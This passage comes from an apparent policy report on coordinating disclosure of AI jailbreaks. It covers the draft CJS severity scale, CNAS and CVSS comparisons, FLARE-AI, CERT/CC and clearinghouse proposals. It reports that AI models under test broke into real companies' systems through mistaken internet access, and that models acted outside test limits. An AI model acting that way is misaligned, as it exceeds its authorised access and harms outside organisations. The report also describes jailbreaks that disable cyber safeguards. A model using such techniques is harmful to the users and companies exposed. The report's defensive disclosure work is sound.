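Amazon did not publish its report, but Anthropic shared it with Moussouris, who had publicly outlined the method by 16 June, two weeks before Anthropic announced the fix. In an ordinary embargo, this could have exposed users, but the affected model was already offline, so attackers gained little. The outline also gave outsiders their first detailed evidence about a major government decision.

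### How the draft severity scale works

Anthropic argued that the dispute had been harder to resolve because developers and governments had no agreed way to judge a jailbreak. It began developing one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early draft after Fable 5's return. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. It covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

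| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other widely available tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up the work of experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How little work it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works at the first or second attempt |
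| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public or very easy to find |

The first axis, capability gain, depends on how much the answers would help someone who already knows how to hack. Unreliable answers reduce it, because the attacker then needs expertise to pick out the good ones. The third axis, ease of weaponization, depends instead on how much the attacker must know about manipulating language models.

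The assessor scores capability gain first. If it is zero, the rating is CJS-0 and the other axes don't matter. Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores:

total = capability gain + breadth + ease of weaponization + discoverability.

The total gives a provisional level, which the assessor may raise but not lower. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include that the jailbreak has revealed a critical and hard-to-find vulnerability in widely used software, that there is no quick fix, or that the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with others. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that Anthropic's examples include a public prompt that disables safeguards across many kinds of attack, rated CJS-4 (the highest level), and a basic database attack copied from common tutorials, rated CJS-0 (the lowest).

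Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how a jailbreak's severity rating depends on the date. This vulnerability in Log4j, a logging tool used in Java applications worldwide, became public in December 2021. It received the maximum CVSS score of 10 (Beraud, 2024). Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell at a time when no other tool can. The capability gain is then well above zero, so the assessor goes on to the other axes.

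Suppose, with invented scores, that the jailbreak gets 4 for capability gain, 0 for breadth because it finds only this vulnerability, 2 for ease of weaponization and 0 for discoverability, for a total of 6. The assessor could then raise the resulting level because Log4Shell was a critical vulnerability in very widely used software.

If someone used the same jailbreak to find Log4Shell today, the capability gain would be zero and the rating would be CJS-0, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell. This would be true even if the jailbreak worked every time and anyone could find it online. The model behaves the same way on both dates, but other tools have improved.

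Amazon's finding would also score CJS-0, or informational, if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same, even though the jailbreak took Fable 5 offline for more than 18 days. An official who thought the method could reveal harder vulnerabilities would give it a higher score for capability gain. The two sides would still disagree, but they could use the scale to see that they need to test whether the method can reveal those harder vulnerabilities.

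### How private reporting lowers the rating

Discoverability is zero when a trusted reporter keeps the technique confidential, so a reporter who follows coordinated disclosure can lower their own report's rating. The lower rating makes sense as a measure of immediate risk, since fewer attackers know a secret technique than a public one. But Anthropic proposes to use the ratings to decide how to respond to new jailbreaks, so a reporter who keeps a jailbreak confidential might wait longer for a fix than one who posts the same jailbreak on social media.

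The rule also doesn't account for rediscovery. Anthropic's draft gives the full discoverability score to a technique so easy to find that it might as well be public, and zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. Amazon's jailbreak could have fit both descriptions, because its researchers found it within about two days of the model's release and did not publish it.

A better rule would base the score on how hard the technique is to rediscover, and give credit for secrecy only until the planned publication date. The provider would then treat a jailbreak due for publication in 30 days as one that will soon be public. The draft lets an assessor raise the level, but it does not name an approaching publication date as a reason to do so.

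### Comparison with CVSS and the CNAS axes

CNAS published its own four axes on 26 June, four days before Anthropic outlined its proposal. "Universality" and "diffusion" largely match Anthropic's breadth and discoverability. "Unlocks" measures how dangerous the information the model reveals is, given whether people could already get it elsewhere. "Depth", which has no direct counterpart in CJS, distinguishes jailbreaks that work in a single exchange from those that last through a long conversation or an agent's extended task.

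| What matters | CJS | CNAS | CVSS base score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger of what the attacker gains | Capability gain | Unlocks | Damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability |
| Range of uses | Breadth | Universality | No separate measure |
| Persistence through long tasks | No separate measure | Depth | No separate measure |
| Difficulty of the attack | Ease of weaponization | Partly covered by diffusion | How easily an attacker can use the flaw |
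| Who can obtain the technique | Discoverability | Diffusion | Outside the base score |
| Combined result | Sum, which assessors may raise | No formula | 0 to 10 |

Depth matters because an AI agent can take many steps on its own. A jailbreak that fails after one answer may reveal a vulnerability, while one that persists may let the model carry out much of an attack. CNAS's axes also cover dangers other than hacking, such as biological and chemical weapons. CNAS gives no rule for combining the axes, so two officials could agree on every axis and still disagree about the overall severity.

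The CVSS base score measures severity, not risk, according to the user guide from FIRST (2023), which owns the system. Log4Shell therefore keeps its base score of 10 however well defenders learn to detect it. CJS combines severity and risk, so its ratings can reflect current danger better, but they go out of date as new models appear. When a company releases a more capable model, it raises the baseline of what is already available, which can lower a jailbreak's rating even though the harm the jailbreak makes possible is unchanged.

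Transferable flaws raise a similar problem, because CJS gives a jailbreak no extra points for working on many companies' models. Such a jailbreak may score lower on capability gain if assessors treat what rival models reveal as already available. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, which predates CJS and comes from a bounty programme that buys jailbreak reports, bases 40% of its score on the range of vendors and models affected.

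Neither CJS nor CNAS accounts for what a particular customer has connected to the model. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that the same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent with access to a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. Software security had a similar problem with CVSS. CISA has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS scores and now uses a decision procedure that considers more of the context. A CJS rating alone would likewise be a poor basis for deciding whether to withdraw a model.

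### Providers as their own graders

Resilient Cyber objects that a scale will lack credibility if it is owned by the companies it is used to judge. It proposes moving the work to a body such as OWASP, a software security non-profit that is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, but this does not affect whether the objection is valid.

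A provider's judgement could do the most damage when scoring capability gain. The provider chooses which other models and tools to use for comparison, tests them itself, and can end the assessment by finding no gain. The rule against lowering a rating doesn't help, because it applies only after the first score. Anthropic would have had strong commercial reasons to give Amazon's report a zero in June, even if it ran the tests honestly.

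The axes are less open to this objection. They are public, and anyone with Amazon's report could repeat Anthropic's comparison on most of the same models. Amazon and several of Anthropic's competitors are also helping to draft the scale. The more serious problem is that few people have the report. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a CVSS score to publish the ratings behind it, so that others can see the basis for the score. A provider could likewise publish a jailbreak's four scores and the names of the comparison models without revealing any prompts.

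Other assessors also have interests that could affect their ratings. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and competes with it for some customers. The government had been fighting Anthropic over military use of its models and had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. An independent assessor would therefore protect the provider from an inflated rating, as well as protecting the public from one that is too low.

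### Governments as recipients of reports

CERT/CC can publish a flaw but cannot take a product off the market, as the US government did within about a day and a half of Jassy's first call. The government's power is useful if a jailbreak is about to cause a disaster and the provider refuses to act. It also means a reporter who tells the government may lose control of what happens next. Jassy had warned Bessent about all leading models, but the order covered only Anthropic's.

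The order's legal basis was uncertain. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that it relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), had set out a voluntary process for testing advanced models before release and expressly declined to authorise mandatory licensing. Agencies had 60 days to design the process, so it did not yet exist when Anthropic released Fable 5. One person familiar with the episode nevertheless described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime".

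CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to handle such reports through a permanent process. The two agencies would reproduce the jailbreak and its variants, test them on other companies' models, judge the severity, inform the rest of the government and decide when publication is safe. They would also meet providers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. The least severe jailbreaks would lead to a patch, more severe ones to broader changes to safeguards and identity checks for users, and the most severe to cutting off public access.

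Such a process would have addressed the main gap in June, when no independent party had published a comparison of Fable 5 with weaker models. But if officials could also decide when researchers may publish, they could keep a finding secret for reasons unrelated to users' safety. CNAS does not set a deadline for deciding when researchers may publish.

Anthropic has since promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards for testing. Officials are therefore likely to hear about any serious jailbreak reported to Anthropic. This could bring a faster response, but it could also discourage reports from researchers who don't want their work to lead to a shutdown. The Fable 5 case gives no evidence about which effect is stronger.

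The case is also a poor guide to how governments treat ordinary people who report vulnerabilities. Few of them work for a chief executive who already talks to the White House, and few providers have such a bad relationship with the administration. An independent researcher with the same finding might have received no reply. It is also unclear whether the shutdown prevented any attack, since attackers could still use the other models that reproduced Amazon's results.

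The executive order of 2 June also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse within 30 days, with the NSA, CISA and voluntary industry partners, to find and validate software vulnerabilities and coordinate their repair. The White House (2026) launched it in July as Gold Eagle. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, it is based in the Treasury and had already begun to take in reports. Anthropic has promised to take part. A bug that a jailbroken model finds in a bank's software falls within the clearinghouse's task, but neither the order nor the launch announcement mentions reports of the jailbreak itself.

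## Proposals for a shared body to coordinate reports

Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models has to report it to each company separately, as Rivasseau did with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Since 2023, researchers and companies have proposed ways for a single report to reach every affected provider. The evidence for these proposals comes mainly from surveys, interviews and small trials, not from cases in which a shared body got a serious jailbreak fixed.

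### From warnings between companies to a shared system

In 2023 Anthropic called on AI developers to disclose risks to one another. Someone reporting a flaw would then not have to contact every company, but the first company they told would decide whether to tell its competitors.

A year later, Cattell and colleagues proposed coordinated flaw disclosure, which concentrates on a different problem: how to decide whether a report about an AI model is valid. It adds four things to software practice:

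- The developer publishes an extended model card, a document that states what the model is for and where its limits lie. Reporters can then compare the model's behaviour with a written standard.
- The scope can expand to include common uses that the developer did not foresee.
- An independent panel settles disputes between reporter and developer.
- An automated process helps to verify and reproduce reports.

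Suppose a developer describes its model as a writing assistant, but many people ask it for medical advice. The developer could reject a report about dangerous medical answers as out of scope. Under coordinated flaw disclosure, the scope could grow to include medical advice. The reporter would still have to show that the bad answers were more than isolated mistakes. If the developer disagreed, the panel would decide.

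The organisers of Generative Red Team 2, an event at the DEF CON 32 hacker conference, tried this approach in 2024. Participants received detailed model cards and submitted statistical evidence through a dedicated platform, and an independent panel handled disputes. Longpre and colleagues conclude that structured outside evaluation is feasible at scale. But the organisers had prepared the documents, platform and panel in advance, and a reporter who emails an unprepared provider has none of these. The event also did not test whether several competing providers would accept the same panel's ruling.

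*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and many of the researchers who later built FLARE-AI, addressed how reports spread between companies. It called for standard report forms and rules of conduct for researchers, provider programmes with a broad scope and safe harbour, and shared infrastructure to send reports to everyone affected. Software security already has versions of all three. The main difference is that the proposed versions would cover safety problems and other flaws that software programmes usually exclude.

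Bounty platforms support the general idea. Cohen and Sherrets's *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* describes a workshop led by Stanford, MIT and Princeton. HackerOne argued there that the methods companies use to manage software vulnerabilities could be adapted for AI. HackerOne has long experience with those methods and sells them.

### How FLARE-AI works

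FLARE-AI is an open-source attempt to build the shared infrastructure. Before designing it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found five problems. Two of the systems were OpenAI's, one was Anthropic's, one was Google's, and the other eight belonged to coordinators, incident databases and similar organisations.

| Problem | What the survey found | FLARE-AI's response |
|---|---|---|
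| Channels are hard to find | Many AI researchers didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels, and even fewer knew about CERT/CC, CISA or MITRE | A page listing 15 reporting systems and when to use each |
| Scope is unclear | Systems accept different kinds of flaw and classify them in incompatible ways | It accepts every kind of flaw and sorts them afterwards |
| Forms collect different information | OpenAI's Bugcrowd form has 7 fields and MITRE's has 53 | Six required fields, with further questions that depend on earlier answers |
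| Recipients rarely share reports | There is little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors | One submission can go to many recipients |
| Evidence may be illegal | Few systems give guidance on child sexual abuse material, which can be a crime even to possess | It blocks such reports and directs people to the proper authorities |

Eight of the 12 systems count as having "sharing and coordination" because they have a process or policy for it, whether or not anyone has used it. The count therefore does not necessarily contradict the fourth problem. Only three systems accept anonymous reports, and nine offer a route to publication.

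The researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Academics were the largest group, with 14 people. Nine experts came from AI developers and four from coordinators, including two from CERT/CC. People who send reports wanted a short form, while people who receive them wanted enough detail to reproduce the flaw. As a compromise, FLARE-AI asks few questions at first and shows others only where they apply.

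Security researchers tried early versions by filing reports about real flaws they had found. They asked for an "unknown" option for the model, because outsiders often can't tell which one a product uses. They also warned that near-identical reports, each with a slightly different prompt, could flood the system. Coordinators wanted to know whether the reporter had already told anyone else.

A FLARE-AI report begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Answering yes to the third stops the submission. The answers to the first two determine which of four types the report belongs to. For example, a jailbreak that nobody has yet misused is filed as a vulnerability report, while a flaw that has harmed someone without any attacker is filed as an incident report.

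The reporter then names the affected models, describes the flaw and its likely harm, adds evidence, and states any plan to publish. FLARE-AI uses these answers to suggest recipients, including the developers of the named models, CERT/CC for security vulnerabilities, and incident databases for harm that has already happened. The reporter can download the report without sending it, or choose from dozens of recipients. FLARE-AI delivers the report by email or directly into the recipient's software, in a standard format that a computer can sort.

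How a report is sorted depends on the reporter's answers. Longpre and colleagues give a sample report based on the 2024 extraction of part of OpenAI's models. The sample is marked as an incident that has already caused harm, although the real researchers had OpenAI's permission and deleted the data. It also lists OpenAI as the only affected developer, although the researchers warned several others. If a reporter filled in the form this way, the other vulnerable providers might not be notified.

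FLARE-AI makes it easier to send a report but leaves much of a coordinator's work to others. Someone still has to test the attack on models the reporter did not try, agree on a publication date and follow up with providers that do not answer. CERT/CC can do some of this if the reporter includes it among the recipients.

FLARE-AI's developers released it in July 2026. Several organisations had promised to connect their systems to it, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had helped with the design. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still described it as an early-stage project that depended on providers choosing to engage. Longpre and colleagues have published trial results that suggest researchers can use the form, but no count of reports sent or answered, or of flaws fixed. They leave its effect on reporting rates and coordination to future research, so there is no evidence that it gets more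 flaws fixed.

### What CERT/CC's AI cases have taught

CERT/CC staff had considered how to handle AI flaws well before these proposals. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring and Householder (2021) imagined that machine learning flaws received CVE identifiers, and followed one such flaw through discovery, report intake, analysis, coordination, disclosure and response. Academic researchers knew about many weaknesses in learning algorithms but had no clear way to communicate with the people who ran systems built on them. Spring and Householder thought shared identifiers could help connect the two groups.

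A coordinator can warn the public about an AI flaw even when the flaw doesn't fit the CVE system, and without first settling whether it is strictly a vulnerability. In 2019, researchers found a way around a machine-learning malware detector made by the company Cylance. Cattell and colleagues recount that CERT/CC published a note about it, although the flaw never received a CVE identifier.

When handling the Inception jailbreak, CERT/CC contacted some companies a month later than others, and its list of notified companies omitted Microsoft, whose product was affected. A coordinator can often find the companies affected by a software flaw by checking who uses the faulty code. With a jailbreak, the coordinator or reporter has to test each model, and may find more affected companies after much of the embargo has passed. CERT/CC could publish on its chosen date, but it could not make companies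 explain what they had fixed.

Coordinators also need to know whether publication is imminent, because a flaw that will become public next week is more urgent than one that will stay secret for three months. Of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, only CERT/CC's and Google's collected this information. FLARE-AI now collects it too.

CERT/CC may not have the staff to handle many more AI reports. It already turns down some valid software reports, and the White House's Gold Eagle programme may have added to the demands on VINCE, the coordination system CERT/CC developed. In August, the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) wrote that Gold Eagle used VINCE to receive and coordinate outside reports. Jailbreak reports also require different skills, because an analyst who can confirm a software bug may not know whether a model's answer would help someone make a biological weapon.

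### Sharing between providers and the clearinghouse proposal

AI companies already have a private channel for sharing information, under an agreement among Frontier Model Forum members that the Forum announced in March 2025. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities specific to frontier AI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use the channel routinely to exchange jailbreaks and the data needed to block them, much as makers of self-driving cars share crash data. They also want the Forum to publish how much members use the channel. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether a jailbreak reported to one member usually reaches the others.

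The agreement could speed up defences, because a provider can trust a competitor's security team more easily than it can trust a stranger. But companies outside the Forum may hear nothing, and members have little reason to tell the public when one of them has ignored a warning.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse, an independent organisation that would make these decisions. It would accept jailbreaks year-round from users and researchers whose identities it had verified. Staff would grade each report by a standard rubric that all the leading providers had helped to write, and outside specialists would check answers that seemed dangerous.

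The clearinghouse would then notify every affected provider and the relevant government bodies at the same time, giving them a limited embargo period in which to respond. During the embargo, it could help providers share defences, for instance by hosting examples for training filters. Afterwards, it would help the reporter publish and would pay them a reward from a fund supplied by the providers. It would also release statistics on jailbreaks and how long they took to fix.

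| Design | Who decides which companies hear of a flaw | What it adds | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | The member that has the information | A private channel between competitors | An agreement, but no public figures on its use |
| Coordinated flaw disclosure | Not its main concern | A written scope and an independent panel | A pilot at DEF CON 32 |
| FLARE-AI | The reporter | One form for many recipients | A survey, expert consultation and trials of the form |
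| CERT/CC | Its analysts | An embargo and a public note | A few AI cases and decades of software cases |
| Clearinghouse | Its staff | Grading, rewards and shared data for defences | None for AI; a partial precedent in CERT/CC |

The CERT/CC precedent supports a neutral body that sends out reports and sets disclosure dates. It offers less guidance on grading dangerous answers, paying reporters or storing attacks to train filters. Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not specify how long the embargo should last. Since a complete fix may never arrive, the embargo would need a fixed end date, and the clearinghouse would have to decide how much a reporter may publish while the attack still works.

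The identity checks would help keep criminals away from any confidential material, but they would also exclude people who want to remain anonymous. Pliny the Liberator and other well-known jailbreakers publish under pseudonyms. FLARE-AI makes contact details optional for this reason, although this makes follow-up questions harder. A clearinghouse could accept anonymous reports and require identification only from people who want payment or access to other material.

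### Irregular and its four clients

Irregular, a testing company, tests how well AI models can hack by having them attack a simulated company. In 2026, some of its test systems had internet access by mistake, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real companies' systems. This was an incident rather than an attack reported by an outsider, but it raised a similar problem because several competing companies needed the same information.

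| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 23–24 July | Anthropic reviews its old tests and finds three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and contacts the affected organisations |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account |
| Same week | Meta confirms an incident |
| 18 September | Google confirms three incidents from May, after The Wall Street Journal reports them |

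Irregular told Axios that it had notified all relevant labs in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). But at least one lab, Anthropic, warned Irregular first, according to the company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic found the incidents itself by reviewing 141,006 test runs. It began the review because OpenAI had just publicly disclosed a separate break-in by OpenAI's own models.

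Irregular did connect some of the cases. OpenAI (2026) writes that Irregular also told it about related incidents at other labs. OpenAI published six days after the notice, but Google took about seven weeks. Irregular had customers to protect and may have had confidentiality obligations, so it was poorly placed to announce all four companies' cases itself. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reported that Irregular declined on 7 August to say whether other clients were affected.

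The separate statements left outsiders with conflicting accounts. Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the public took one supplier's mistake for a series of unrelated failures by different models. But treating everything as a single issue can hide how many incidents occurred. In its August review, Irregular traced the activity to one test scenario and gave no total number of incidents, while Anthropic had described three incidents in three different scenarios. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that incidents with the same cause are still separate.

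A coordinator could have asked all four developers for their dates, affected systems and test scenarios, then published a combined account. It might also have found out whether any outside company had suffered more than one intrusion. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all describe a fictional target that shared its name with something real, but their public statements don't show whether it was the same target each time.

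A common publication date for all four companies would have delayed Anthropic's warning, in which it urged other labs to check their own tests. CERT/CC's usual 45 days, counted from Irregular's notice to OpenAI, would have ended on 12 September. Google would have had to publish six days earlier than it did, but Anthropic would have had to wait more than six weeks longer. Once Irregular had closed the internet connection, there was also no secret attack method for an embargo to protect. A coordinator would have done better to let each company publish when ready and set a deadline for the rest.

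The UK's AI Security Institute handled a different incident that summer in a way closer to this. It discovered on 28 July that models had acted outside the limits of its tests, told OpenAI on 3 August and published a report that week. The Record notes that the report named the models, counted the incidents and gave the detection times. The institute ran the tests itself and could count the incidents across two developers, so it did not need a separate coordinator. It also had no commercial clients to protect.

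### Objections to a shared body

A clearinghouse that stored working jailbreaks would be an attractive target for criminals and spies. One break-in could expose unfixed flaws in every major provider's models. Bounty platforms already face a similar risk because they hold confidential reports for many companies, but universal jailbreaks would be unusually easy to use, since an attacker might need only to copy a prompt.

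FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports centrally, but its published design lets recipients retrieve reports and export them in bulk, so recipients or other organisations would still have collections to protect. The clearinghouse would need the attack itself, at least long enough to grade it. It could then delete the prompts and keep only the dates and scores, but it could not then test whether the attack worked on later models. Keeping the prompts offline would be a reasonable compromise for the most serious cases.

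Each additional recipient also makes a leak more likely, which is one reason Project Zero generally refuses to share its reports. If each recipient independently had a 2% chance of leaking a report during the embargo (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak among *n* recipients would be 1 − 0.98^*n*, which is about 15% for eight recipients and about 45% for thirty. This is why a coordinator should not send a working attack to everyone on its list.

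FLARE-AI's design would let developers receive the technical details of a report while incident databases receive only public information. A coordinator could similarly send full details of an attack to providers whose models had failed a test, and a general warning to the rest. This would take more work than automatic delivery, because someone would have to run the tests.

Providers may refuse to take part. Longpre and colleagues consulted the developers of only four of the eight services on which Inception worked, leaving out those of Copilot, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral's service. FLARE-AI can still email a company that does not cooperate, but the email may end up in the same neglected inbox that the reporter could have written to directly. In the *Whisper Leak* case, several companies did not answer even when Microsoft's security staff helped to contact them.

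Legal terms could also keep reports out. Someone who has submitted a jailbreak under an NDA may not be allowed to send it to a clearinghouse unless the provider adds an exception. Faegre Drinker says the future is uncertain for a 2015 US law whose protections encourage companies to share information about cyber threats. Without such protection, companies that fear lawsuits may hesitate to join. A coordinator would also create an independent record of each warning, even if the provider ignored it. That record would give providers a stronger reason to respond to reports, but perhaps also a reason to oppose creating the body.

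Competitive pressure might lead some companies to join. If a clearinghouse published how long each provider took to respond to reports, customers could compare providers and see which ones refused to take part. This would work best on providers that sell to cautious businesses and less well on those whose users want a model with few restrictions.

A coordinator could not force a provider to fix anything. CERT/CC's threat to publish on a set date is weaker for a dangerous jailbreak, because publishing the full method could harm people who have never used the product. The coordinator could instead publish the provider's name, the jailbreak's severity and whether it still works. This would embarrass the company without giving attackers the prompt, but they would still learn which provider's model is vulnerable.

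Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that a clearinghouse's records could eventually support mandatory deadlines for fixes. A government would have to set and enforce these deadlines, which CNAS's proposed process would allow for the most serious jailbreaks. FLARE-AI is not yet ready to serve as a reporting channel for regulators because it does not prepare reports in the format that the EU's AI Office or national authorities require, and it leaves it to some of its recipients to forward the reports.
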